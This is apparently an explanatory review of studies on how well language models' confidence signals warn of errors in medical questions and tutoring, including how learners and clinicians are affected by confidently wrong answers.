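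How well token probability warns of errors also depends on the language. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly better than chance. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that these small models had seen too little Chinese text in training. A developer who tests the signal in English therefore cannot assume that it works in other languages patients use.

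An app could not show uncorrected token probability as a percentage, because the probabilities were too high for most models. For four of them, the best threshold rounded to 100%. Recalibration could fix this, as it can for stated confidence. A harder problem is that every question in the study had a single-letter answer, while advice to a patient takes several sentences and the doubtful part may be one dose. Bentegeac and colleagues also tried perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, but it did worse than the single letter's probability for every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77, even though the replies were only two short sentences.

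### Newer models on medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, June 2026) tested six closed models, each on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public set of medical exam questions from India. The models explained their answers, then rated their confidence in them from 0 to 100 in reply to a second request.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
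|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

On these questions, GPT-5 nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model from 2025, was about as accurate as GPT-4o, a 2024 flagship, and better calibrated. The ECEs of the three GPT-5 models are also close to those that ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured on non-medical questions, which all three answered correctly much less often.

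Gemini 2.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 mini and nano but was no better calibrated. Its mean confidence was at most 99.8% (its accuracy plus its ECE), and must have been near that limit if it was overconfident at every confidence level. The corresponding limit for GPT-5 nano is 93.8%. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still hardly ever lower its confidence. Gemini got a tenth of the questions wrong, and a doctor using it would have had almost no warning of those errors.

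Boie and colleagues suggest that calibration may worsen faster than accuracy as models get smaller. Their figures only partly support this. From GPT-5 to GPT-5 nano, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 46%, but the error rate rose by 73%. From GPT-5 mini to nano, the error rate rose by four points and ECE did not change. They also take an ECE of 0.10 to mean that at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong, but this cannot be inferred from ECE.

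MedMCQA has been public since 2022, so the models' training data may include some of its questions. That would raise the models' accuracy and make their high confidence look more justified than it would be with a new patient.

### Dividing confidence among the options

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked for confidence in a different way in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* and got very different numbers. They had 12 models divide 100% among the four options of each question. The 1,965 questions were 655 originals in five specialties and two GPT-4 rewordings of each original.

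| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +30 points | −1.9 points |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 0 points | +2.1 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +32 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6 points | +5.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −11 points | +5.4 points |

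In both open families, the larger model was more accurate but stated lower confidence, by 18 points for Qwen2 and 23 for Llama 3. By contrast, Michael and colleagues found that the small and large Llama 3.1 models stated nearly the same confidence. GPT-4o was underconfident here, although it typically stated 90% or more in the tests by Bentegeac and colleagues. The larger models may have given the other options some weight because the four numbers had to add up to 100, but the study did not compare prompts.

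Lower average confidence did not make the errors much easier to find. Omar and colleagues report that the largest difference between confidence in right and wrong answers was 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, although their table gives 5.9 for Llama 3 70B. A doctor who saw 64% on one answer and 59% on another would have no reason to treat them differently. Qwen2 7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

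### Differences between specialties

Pooled results can hide a subject where a model is unusually unreliable. Boie and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and averaged the six models' ECE in each specialty. The average was lowest for skin diseases (0.041) and highest for social and preventive medicine (0.141). The models were overconfident throughout on preventive medicine, which covers topics people often ask about, such as vaccination and screening.

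The researchers suggest that skin diseases may be well represented in the training data and have clearer right answers, while preventive medicine questions depend more on context. The skin questions may also have been easier. Accuracy was highest where ECE was lowest and lowest where ECE was highest, as the hard-easy effect would produce in any subject. The researchers did not measure the questions' difficulty, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

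Chance also plays a part, because each specialty had only 100 questions. If a model is right about 88% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, and the difference between two specialties has a margin of about nine. The gap between the best and worst ECE was ten points, but it is the largest of the 190 possible comparisons among the 20 specialties, and some of those would look large by luck. All six models answered the same questions, so a batch that happened to be hard would have affected all of them.

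The finding is a good reason to test a medical model separately in each subject it will cover, but it is weaker evidence that models are most overconfident in preventive medicine.

### Medical images

Larger models were not better calibrated on questions about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about X-rays and other scans, such as which organ is visible or whether anything is abnormal. The confidence in this table is agreement among 20 repeated answers to the same question, not a number the model stated.

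| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | +30 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | +34 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | +30 points |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | +22 points |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | +19 points |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | +22 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | +21 points |
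| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | +28 points |

The result fits the explanation that larger models look better calibrated mainly because they are right more often, since the larger models here were not much more accurate. The largest InternVL3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy and confidence both rose by nine points from the smallest model to the largest, so the gap between them did not change. Byun and colleagues also compared each model with the next larger one in its family, separately for different kinds of questions. Calibration improved in 8 of 15 comparisons and got worse in 7.

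They also had the models state their confidence. Average ECE for the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters was 0.243 on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and 0.419 on open ones. The difference matters because patients mostly ask open questions, while most medical studies of confidence use multiple choice. Platt scaling lowered the two figures to 0.038 and 0.042 but left AUROC unchanged, as Shen proved it must.

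To improve AUROC, the researchers added information about whether an answer depended on the image. A model that has learned that most chest X-rays in its training data were normal can answer "normal" without using the X-ray it is given. Altering the image and checking whether the probabilities of the answers change can detect this. Combining such a signal with stated confidence raised AUROC on open questions by about 0.10 on average, but it requires extra computation on every question.

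### Errors that could harm a patient

All the studies so far count every wrong answer equally, but telling a nurse to give a dangerous dose does more harm than confusing two names for the same harmless condition. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors by how much harm they could do. They tested 34 open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters on 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology.

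Before any model answered, a radiologist labeled every answer option. An option was high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and unsafe if it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. One question described a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel. The correct answer was scimitar syndrome, a rare malformation. Two of the wrong options were high-risk because they would have led to different operations or urgent surgical assessment. The third, an overlapping condition, would not have changed the treatment.

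Wind and colleagues call an error dangerous overconfidence if the answer is wrong, the chosen option is high-risk or unsafe, and the model's confidence is at least 0.80. The models did not state this confidence. The researchers had most of them answer each question 20 times and calculated how far the answers agreed:

Confidence = 1 − H / ln(K + 1), where H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

K is the number of options, and p(a) is the share of the repeated answers that were option a. The extra 1 stands for replies with no usable answer. If all 20 answers agree, H is zero and confidence is 1. With four options, a split of 19 to 1 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a split of 18 to 2 gives 0.798, just below the limit. A dangerously overconfident model therefore gave the same harmful answer at least 19 times out of 20 on a four-option question.

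This agreement means that asking again would rarely have exposed the error. But a user would see the agreement only by asking repeatedly, so the measure does not show how often a patient would read "95% sure" next to a harmful answer. On questions without supplied text, the models chose a high-risk option 12.0% of the time, and 8.0% of their answers met the definition of dangerous overconfidence. Average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

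Asking a different model may not help either. Wind and colleagues grouped models in threes and counted how often all three chose the same wrong option. When no text was supplied, this happened on an average of 5.9% of the questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error, and all 34 got the worst of these questions wrong. Someone who gets the same answer from three chatbots may therefore greatly overestimate how safe it is to follow.

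The exact rates depend on who judges the harm. A second radiologist, who was not board-certified and had two years' less experience, labeled 69% of the options high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. They agreed on 60% of the options. The second radiologist agreed with 269 of the first one's 289 high-risk labels, so most of the disagreements were over options that only the second labeled high-risk. The reported rate of harmful errors would probably have been higher with the second radiologist's labels.

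### What supplied evidence changes

Wind and colleagues also tested whether giving the models additional text would make them safer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a library and places relevant passages before the question. The researchers tested a standard version with articles from Radiopaedia, an online reference work, and an agentic version, in which a program broke the question into steps, searched for each one and wrote a report. They compared both with short explanations that the radiologist had written for each question.

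| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

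The radiologist's explanation cut dangerous overconfidence by four fifths, and it did so in all 34 models. But the radiologist wrote it knowing the right answer. For example, the right option in a question about treating blocked leg arteries was that patients normally take two blood-thinning drugs after receiving a stent. The radiologist wrote that this treatment reduces the risk of blockage after a stent and that guidelines recommend it, so a model only had to match the explanation to the option. Wind and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve.

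Real retrieval helped far less. Models were more accurate with agentic retrieval than with standard retrieval, but their overall level of dangerous overconfidence was the same as with no text. Compared with no text, dangerous overconfidence rose in 18 of the 34 models and fell in 14. A well-organized report that points to the wrong diagnosis may make a model repeat that diagnosis more consistently. On one question, all 34 models chose a high-risk option with agentic retrieval.

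The explanations made harmful errors rarer but did not make the remaining ones easier to spot. High-risk errors made up about 45% of all errors both without text and with the radiologist's explanation. Average confidence in the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the text supplied to the model than on the model itself. In their analysis, the kind of text accounted for 38% of the variation in dangerous overconfidence and the model family for 17%. This comparison overstates the importance of text for two reasons. First, each family contains models of very different sizes, and the effect of size within a family is part of the 37% of variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. Second, two of the six kinds of text nearly gave the answer away, which makes the choice of text look more powerful than it would be in practice.

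### Small models with and without a text

The study reports results separately for some of its models, which allows a rough comparison by size. Each question counts for half a percentage point, so small differences in this table mean little. The two Llama models are also from different generations, so they differ in more than size.

| Model | No text: accuracy | No text: high-risk errors | No text: dangerous overconfidence | Standard retrieval: high-risk errors | Standard retrieval: dangerous overconfidence |
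|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.9% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 82.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Larger models made fewer high-risk errors, with or without retrieval, but not consistently fewer dangerously overconfident ones. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made 18 high-risk errors, compared with 28 for Llama 3 8B, but it repeated nearly all of them when asked again. With retrieval, the smaller models had lower rates of dangerous overconfidence, apparently because their wrong answers varied more between attempts. This variation helps only if an app asks several times and compares the answers; a patient who asks once is still more likely to get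 a harmful answer from a smaller model.

Given the radiologist's explanation and one distracting sentence, Qwen3 4B answered 92.9% of the questions correctly and made high-risk errors on 3.5%. The much larger Mistral model made as many high-risk errors under the same conditions and more than twice as many without any text. A small model with the right passage can therefore be safer than a very large one without it, at least on questions that the passage answers.

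Ren's assistant for midwives in Zanzibar includes a library of guidelines, so the model can look up the safe breathing rate for a patient on magnesium sulfate and apply it rather than rely on memory. For such an app, faithfulness to the text matters more than wide medical knowledge. A more capable model that answers from memory instead of the guideline could tell the nurse to give a dose the guideline forbids, while a weaker model that follows the guideline would tell her to withhold it.

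Faithfulness protects the patient only when the search finds the right passage. If the search returned a paragraph on the usual dosing schedule and missed the one on breathing, a faithful model would tell the nurse to continue on schedule. Its stated confidence might be higher because it had a source. An app can reduce this risk by showing the passage next to the answer, so the nurse can see whether it mentions the breathing rate she entered. This would be a better check than "95% sure", because she is trained to judge whether a guideline fits a patient but has no way to judge the percentage.

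### What exam questions leave out

An exam question is written to include all the facts needed to answer it, leave out most others and have one best option. Patients don't prepare their questions this way. They may mention a headache but not the medicine they started last week, or describe their most frightening symptom instead of the most important one. The best reply is then often another question, which is rarely an option on an exam.

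*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians and language models on 100 questions containing familiar cues that pointed to a wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes blood thinners, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. In 53 of the questions, one option was to seek more information before acting. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best models, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored about 50%.

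The models were overconfident, especially smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers measured confidence by agreement among 15 repeated answers, so this result, too, concerns consistency rather than stated confidence. They designed the questions to mislead models, so the scores don't measure how often models fail with ordinary patients. The results do show that a model can do well on standard exams and still act when it should have asked for more information.

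In a randomized trial from Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

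Most of the models' medical knowledge did not reach the participants, who often gave the model only part of the information and did not always accept its correct suggestions. None of the three models is small, and the trial did not examine stated confidence. Still, it suggests that a model's accuracy on exam questions is a poor guide to how well patients will do when they use it.

Missing information also limits what calibration on exam questions can show about calibration on patients' questions. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, but is right 90% of the time when a message contains the decisive fact and 50% of the time when it does not. The model looks perfectly calibrated on exam questions, which include the fact. If four in ten patients leave it out, the model is right on only 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of their questions, so its stated confidence is 16 points too high.

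The nurse's question shows how easily this could happen. If she had left out the breathing rate, the model could not have identified the dose as dangerous, and the only safe reply would have been to ask for the rate. The labeled questions for recalibrating such an app should therefore be messages as nurses and patients actually write them, including any that omit needed details, and the right reply to some will be to ask for those details.

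## High-confidence errors in tutoring

A student is less able than a nurse to check a model's answer, because judging it takes the knowledge the student is trying to acquire. A nurse who doubts an answer about magnesium sulfate can compare it with a guideline she has been trained to read.

In an invented example, a student in her first statistics course gets a p-value of 0.03 and asks a small model what it means. The model replies that there is a 3% chance that her result is due to luck alone, and adds that it is "95% sure". This is a common mistake. A p-value is actually the chance of getting data at least as extreme as hers if there were no real effect. The reply uses the right vocabulary and the number from her own result, and she would already need to understand p-values to notice the error.

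She could open a textbook, but if she only half understands the definition there, she may take it to confirm the reply. The earlier rule for when to check an answer assumed that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, she loses less by accepting the answer unchecked whenever

p > 1 − c/(d × L)

As before, p is the chance that the answer is right, c the effort of checking and L the harm from a mistake. With c = 1 and L = 10, checking is worthwhile when p is below 90% if a check catches every error, but only when p is below 50% if it catches one error in five. If the model is right 65% of the time and the student catches one error in five, she loses an average of 3.5 per answer by accepting everything and 3.8 by checking everything. Advice to check more often therefore helps a beginner little unless her checks also get better.

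### How many errors learners catch

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems in a setting similar to an online course. They could use the chatbot as they liked, read an online textbook or search the internet. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus by reporting one.

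Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university announcement. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group that saw no errors. Undetected errors also lowered participants' belief in their own ability.

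Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but if many had, the practice scores would probably not have fallen by half. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of 30 points or more would be hard to explain by those differences alone.

Li gives two main reasons for the missed errors. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for someone whose beliefs are mostly right, but a beginner with no beliefs about the topic finds no conflict, and one with a misconception may find a conflict only when the chatbot is right. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better, which Li attributes partly to its eloquent and confident replies. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

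Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report an error. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for participants who knew less about statistics beforehand. The announcement does not give the size of these differences or explain why women were affected more. Li suggests keeping chatbots out of lessons that introduce a concept and using them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

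The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real tutor makes them. It also didn't test a small model or confidence stated as a percentage. In a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, reported by the public broadcaster KQED, ChatGPT got 29% of statistics problems wrong. Asking repeatedly and keeping the most common answer cut that to 13%, and cut errors in basic algebra from 25% to zero. If learners caught real errors as rarely as planted ones, they would miss about 11 of the 13 wrong answers in every 100 statistics problems. Current models make fewer mistakes than the ChatGPT version in that study.

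Another experiment had more hopeful results. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups to work on twelve mathematics problems. One group received feedback that was always right, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognizing wrong feedback, which fits Li's account of why beginners miss errors.

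The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. This may be chance, but learners can also spot errors more easily from a tutor that is always wrong than from one that is mostly reliable. A small model mixes right and wrong answers, so it is closer to the half-wrong feedback. The learners answered the same questions before and after the feedback, so the experiment does not show whether they could solve new ones.

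### Warnings on every answer

If confident wording is part of the problem, a tutor could express doubt instead. In a second study, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty in words. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

The mixed result makes sense, because a warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. If a tutor gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the student has time to check 30 properly, the warning doesn't help the student choose which 30 to check.

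| Warnings | Error rate with a warning | Error rate without a warning | Errors found in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 6 on average |
| On all 100 answers | 20% | – | 6 on average |
| On 15 wrong and 15 right answers | 50% | 7% | 15 |

The constant warning doesn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither does stating "95% sure" every time. Both have an AUROC of 0.5. The warning can still lower her trust in the tutor as a whole, which helps if she trusted it too much, but she will then also doubt the 80 answers that were right. If she stops using the tutor without replacing it, she avoids its errors but also loses its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that learners need a more credible signal of uncertainty, and help staying engaged when they set the chatbot aside.

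They also tested shorter replies, which helped learners detect errors in logic, perhaps because a flawed step is easier to see in a short argument. Learners did not consult other resources more often, however.

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a milder constant warning with 199 students in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university. The students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor running on GPT-4, a large model. For about half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check them.

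The tutor explained this question badly to many students. Their average score fell by 0.10 out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. They had been somewhat wary of chatbots before the experiment, rating their reliability at an average of only 3.15 out of 7. No group revised its answers without the tutor, so the experiment cannot show how much of either change the tutor caused.

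Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 on average, and those who did not lost 0.14. A difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the reminder had no effect, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Bo and colleagues write that the reminder improved performance, but students who saw it still lost marks, so at best it reduced the loss. The researchers also warn that it may stop working once students get used to it.

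Several students wanted to know more about the tutor's accuracy, and one suggested that "a % confidence in its answer would be nice". With a small model that gives about 95% almost every time, that percentage would be another signal that barely changes, so it would do little to help students tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Small models as graders

Some small models do state confidence that varies usefully, at least when they grade. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Tyler Burleigh of Khan Academy, an online education provider, tested the small models from three closed model families. High-school students had solved a mathematics problem and then explained their reasoning to a chatbot. Each model read the conversation, judged whether the student had met a criterion, such as understanding a particular concept, and stated its confidence. Three experts had rated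 each of the 2,100 decisions, and their majority view counted as correct.

The mean confidences in this table are calculated from separate figures in the paper for decisions on which the experts agreed and disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Different values stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 90% | 0.042 | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 82% | 0.073 | 0.757 | 36 |
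| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 99% | 0.097 | 0.678 | 3 |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look. Students had met the criterion in only a quarter of the cases, so a grader that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time.

Claude Haiku was well calibrated, and its confidence separated right from wrong decisions much better than most small models' stated confidence does on exam questions. Its stated confidence averaged 91% where the experts agreed and 83% where they disagreed. Gemini Flash-Lite stated near-maximum confidence on almost every decision and was wrong on about one in ten. On the 10% of decisions where the experts disagreed, its mean confidence was 98%, but it matched the majority only about 61% of the time, as inferred from its calibration error on those decisions.

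Burleigh then simulated escalation, which sends low-confidence decisions to a larger model of the same family. The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The saving is relative to using the larger model for every decision.

| Small and large model | Escalated | Agreement: small alone | Agreement: with escalation | Agreement: large alone | Cost saving |
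|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

A thousand decisions cost $1.64 with Claude Haiku and $9.49 with Claude Opus. Sending 7% of them to Opus as well as Haiku brings the total to about $2.27, 76% less than Opus alone. Haiku alone would save 83%, but sending those 7% to Opus roughly halves the loss in agreement.

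GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so the system escalated nearly half of its decisions. This lowered agreement only slightly but used up much of the saving. Gemini Flash-Lite was overconfident and reported almost the same confidence everywhere, so no threshold could pick out enough of its errors. It was the only family in which escalation did clearly worse than the large model alone.

On the 139 decisions that Haiku escalated to the larger model, agreement with the experts rose from 0.211 to 0.471, which is still low. Some of these cases may have no clear right answer, and a teacher would be a better judge of them than a more expensive model. The results come from only four mathematics problems and one way of asking for confidence, so a school should test the method on its own material before relying on it.

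### Why advising a learner is harder

A grader in Burleigh's system receives the problem, a detailed criterion and the student's whole explanation, then chooses between "met" and "not met". A program reads the grader's stated confidence and sends doubtful decisions to a larger model, so the student never has to interpret the number. A tutoring model, by contrast, writes an open-ended answer to whatever the student asks, and the student usually sees it at once. If the model's confidence is low, the student has to decide what to do about it, and Li's results suggest that students will often decide badly.

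Claude Haiku's good calibration as a grader is therefore no evidence that a student could rely on its stated confidence in an explanation. Grading and tutoring also require different abilities. A tutor often has to find where a student's reasoning went wrong, but a grader can decide whether an explanation meets a criterion without doing so. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reports that models which do very well on mathematics word problems still struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution.

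Grading can still affect what a student learns. In the Khan Academy exercise, the conversation ends once the student has met all the criteria. If a grader wrongly marks them as met with high confidence, the conversation ends before she discovers her misunderstanding.

### Cheaper and offline tutors

Evidence on the quality of small models as tutors is thinner, and the available studies measure their answers instead of their stated confidence. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared feedback from ten commercial models on synthetic computer science assignments. Reasoning models wrote more factual and educationally effective feedback than lightweight ones. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the two groups also differ in whether they reason before answering. The ratings came from a GPT-4.1 model that the researchers had trained on expert judgments. It matched the experts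 79.8% of the time.

Their main proposal is to have such a reviewer read feedback before the student does and ask the tutor to rewrite anything poor or false. The job of catching errors then no longer falls to the student, who is least able to do it. However, the reviewer will also miss some errors, and a tutor that runs offline on a phone may have no second model.

In *There Are No Silly Questions*, Yilmaz and Kostas (2026) tested 14 offline models for teaching Turkish to heritage learners, who typically grow up speaking Turkish at home in a country with another main language. Each model answered ten questions, most of them with a false premise. One asked how long the ferry takes from Ankara to İzmir, although Ankara is far from the sea. In another, a student said her teacher had told her that two and two make five. Each answer earned up to ten points for accuracy, for not inventing anything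 and for an encouraging tone.

| Model | Parameters | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 7 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 10 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 21 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 66 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 75 |
| Ministral 3 (reasoning) | 3 billion | 14 |
| Ministral 3 (reasoning) | 8 billion | 29 |
| Ministral 3 (reasoning) | 14 billion | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 version (reasoning) | 8 billion | 30 |
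| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 31 billion | 85 |

Within the Gemma and Ministral families, scores rose with size, and the models small enough to run on an ordinary phone scored very poorly. Weaker models invented ferry routes. If a model did the same while tutoring, a learner whose question contained a misconception would get an answer that confirmed it. Apple's on-device model showed a similar weakness, confidently answering most questions that contained a false premise.

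Size only partly explains the scores, since the three models with 8 billion parameters scored 29, 30 and 70. Yilmaz and Kostas recommend reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters as the best balance of cost and safety. Their scores support this only at 14 billion, because both 8-billion-parameter reasoning models did far worse than Llama, which is not a reasoning model.

Because there are only ten questions, one question can change a model's score by ten points. One question asked for the shortest Turkish word beginning with "ğ", but no Turkish word begins with that letter. The paper says that large models handled this correctly, but in its table GLM-4.7 Flash, the best model overall, scored zero on the question, and only Gemma 3 12B scored more than three.

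The better models were also slow on the researchers' computer. Ministral 14B took between 48 seconds and almost four minutes per answer, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took about five minutes on seven of the ten questions. A student is unlikely to wait that long, so a school without a reliable internet connection may have to choose between a fast tutor that accepts false premises and a slow one that usually corrects them. The test involved no learners and did not measure the models' confidence.

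### A tutor under supervision

The best classroom results come from an AI tutor whose messages a human tutor checked first. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial with Eedi, a mathematics learning platform. LearnLM is a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model of undisclosed size, that Google trained further for teaching. When a student got a question wrong, the platform gave them a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM. One of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM message before the student saw it.

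| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did better with either kind of tutoring than with hints. On the next topic, students with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with a human tutor, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial therefore supports the claim that supervised LearnLM was about as good as a human tutor, but is only weak evidence that it was better.

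LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged. A later review found five factual errors, or about 0.1% of all drafts, and nothing harmful. The reviewers checked only the 926 messages that tutors had edited or replaced, so they would have missed any error in an approved message. The true rate may be higher, although a qualified mathematics teacher is much more likely than a student to notice a wrong statement about school mathematics.

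Besides supervision, the platform reduced the risk of errors by giving LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception that probably caused it, and an explanation of the right answer. This left the model much less to get wrong, as the radiologist's explanations did in the test by Wind and colleagues. LearnLM was also instructed to guide the student with short questions and not to reveal the answer. A question such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?" contains few claims that could be false. The LearnLM team acknowledges that subjects such as history and literature rarely offer such clear-cut material.

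Most of the tutors' edits had little to do with facts. Tutors changed the pace of the conversation in 44.3% of their edits, often because a student was losing patience with further questions, and the tone in 19.5%. This suggests that factual errors might stay rare without a supervisor when the model is given the answer, but the trial had no unsupervised group to test this.

Most schools cannot afford a human tutor who reads every message, and an offline app cannot provide one. The explanations are easier to supply because teachers need to write them only once. An offline app could store them for every exercise in its course, much as Ren's assistant stores medical guidelines. They would help with the exercises, but a small model would still have to answer from memory when a student asks a question of her own, like the one about the p-value.
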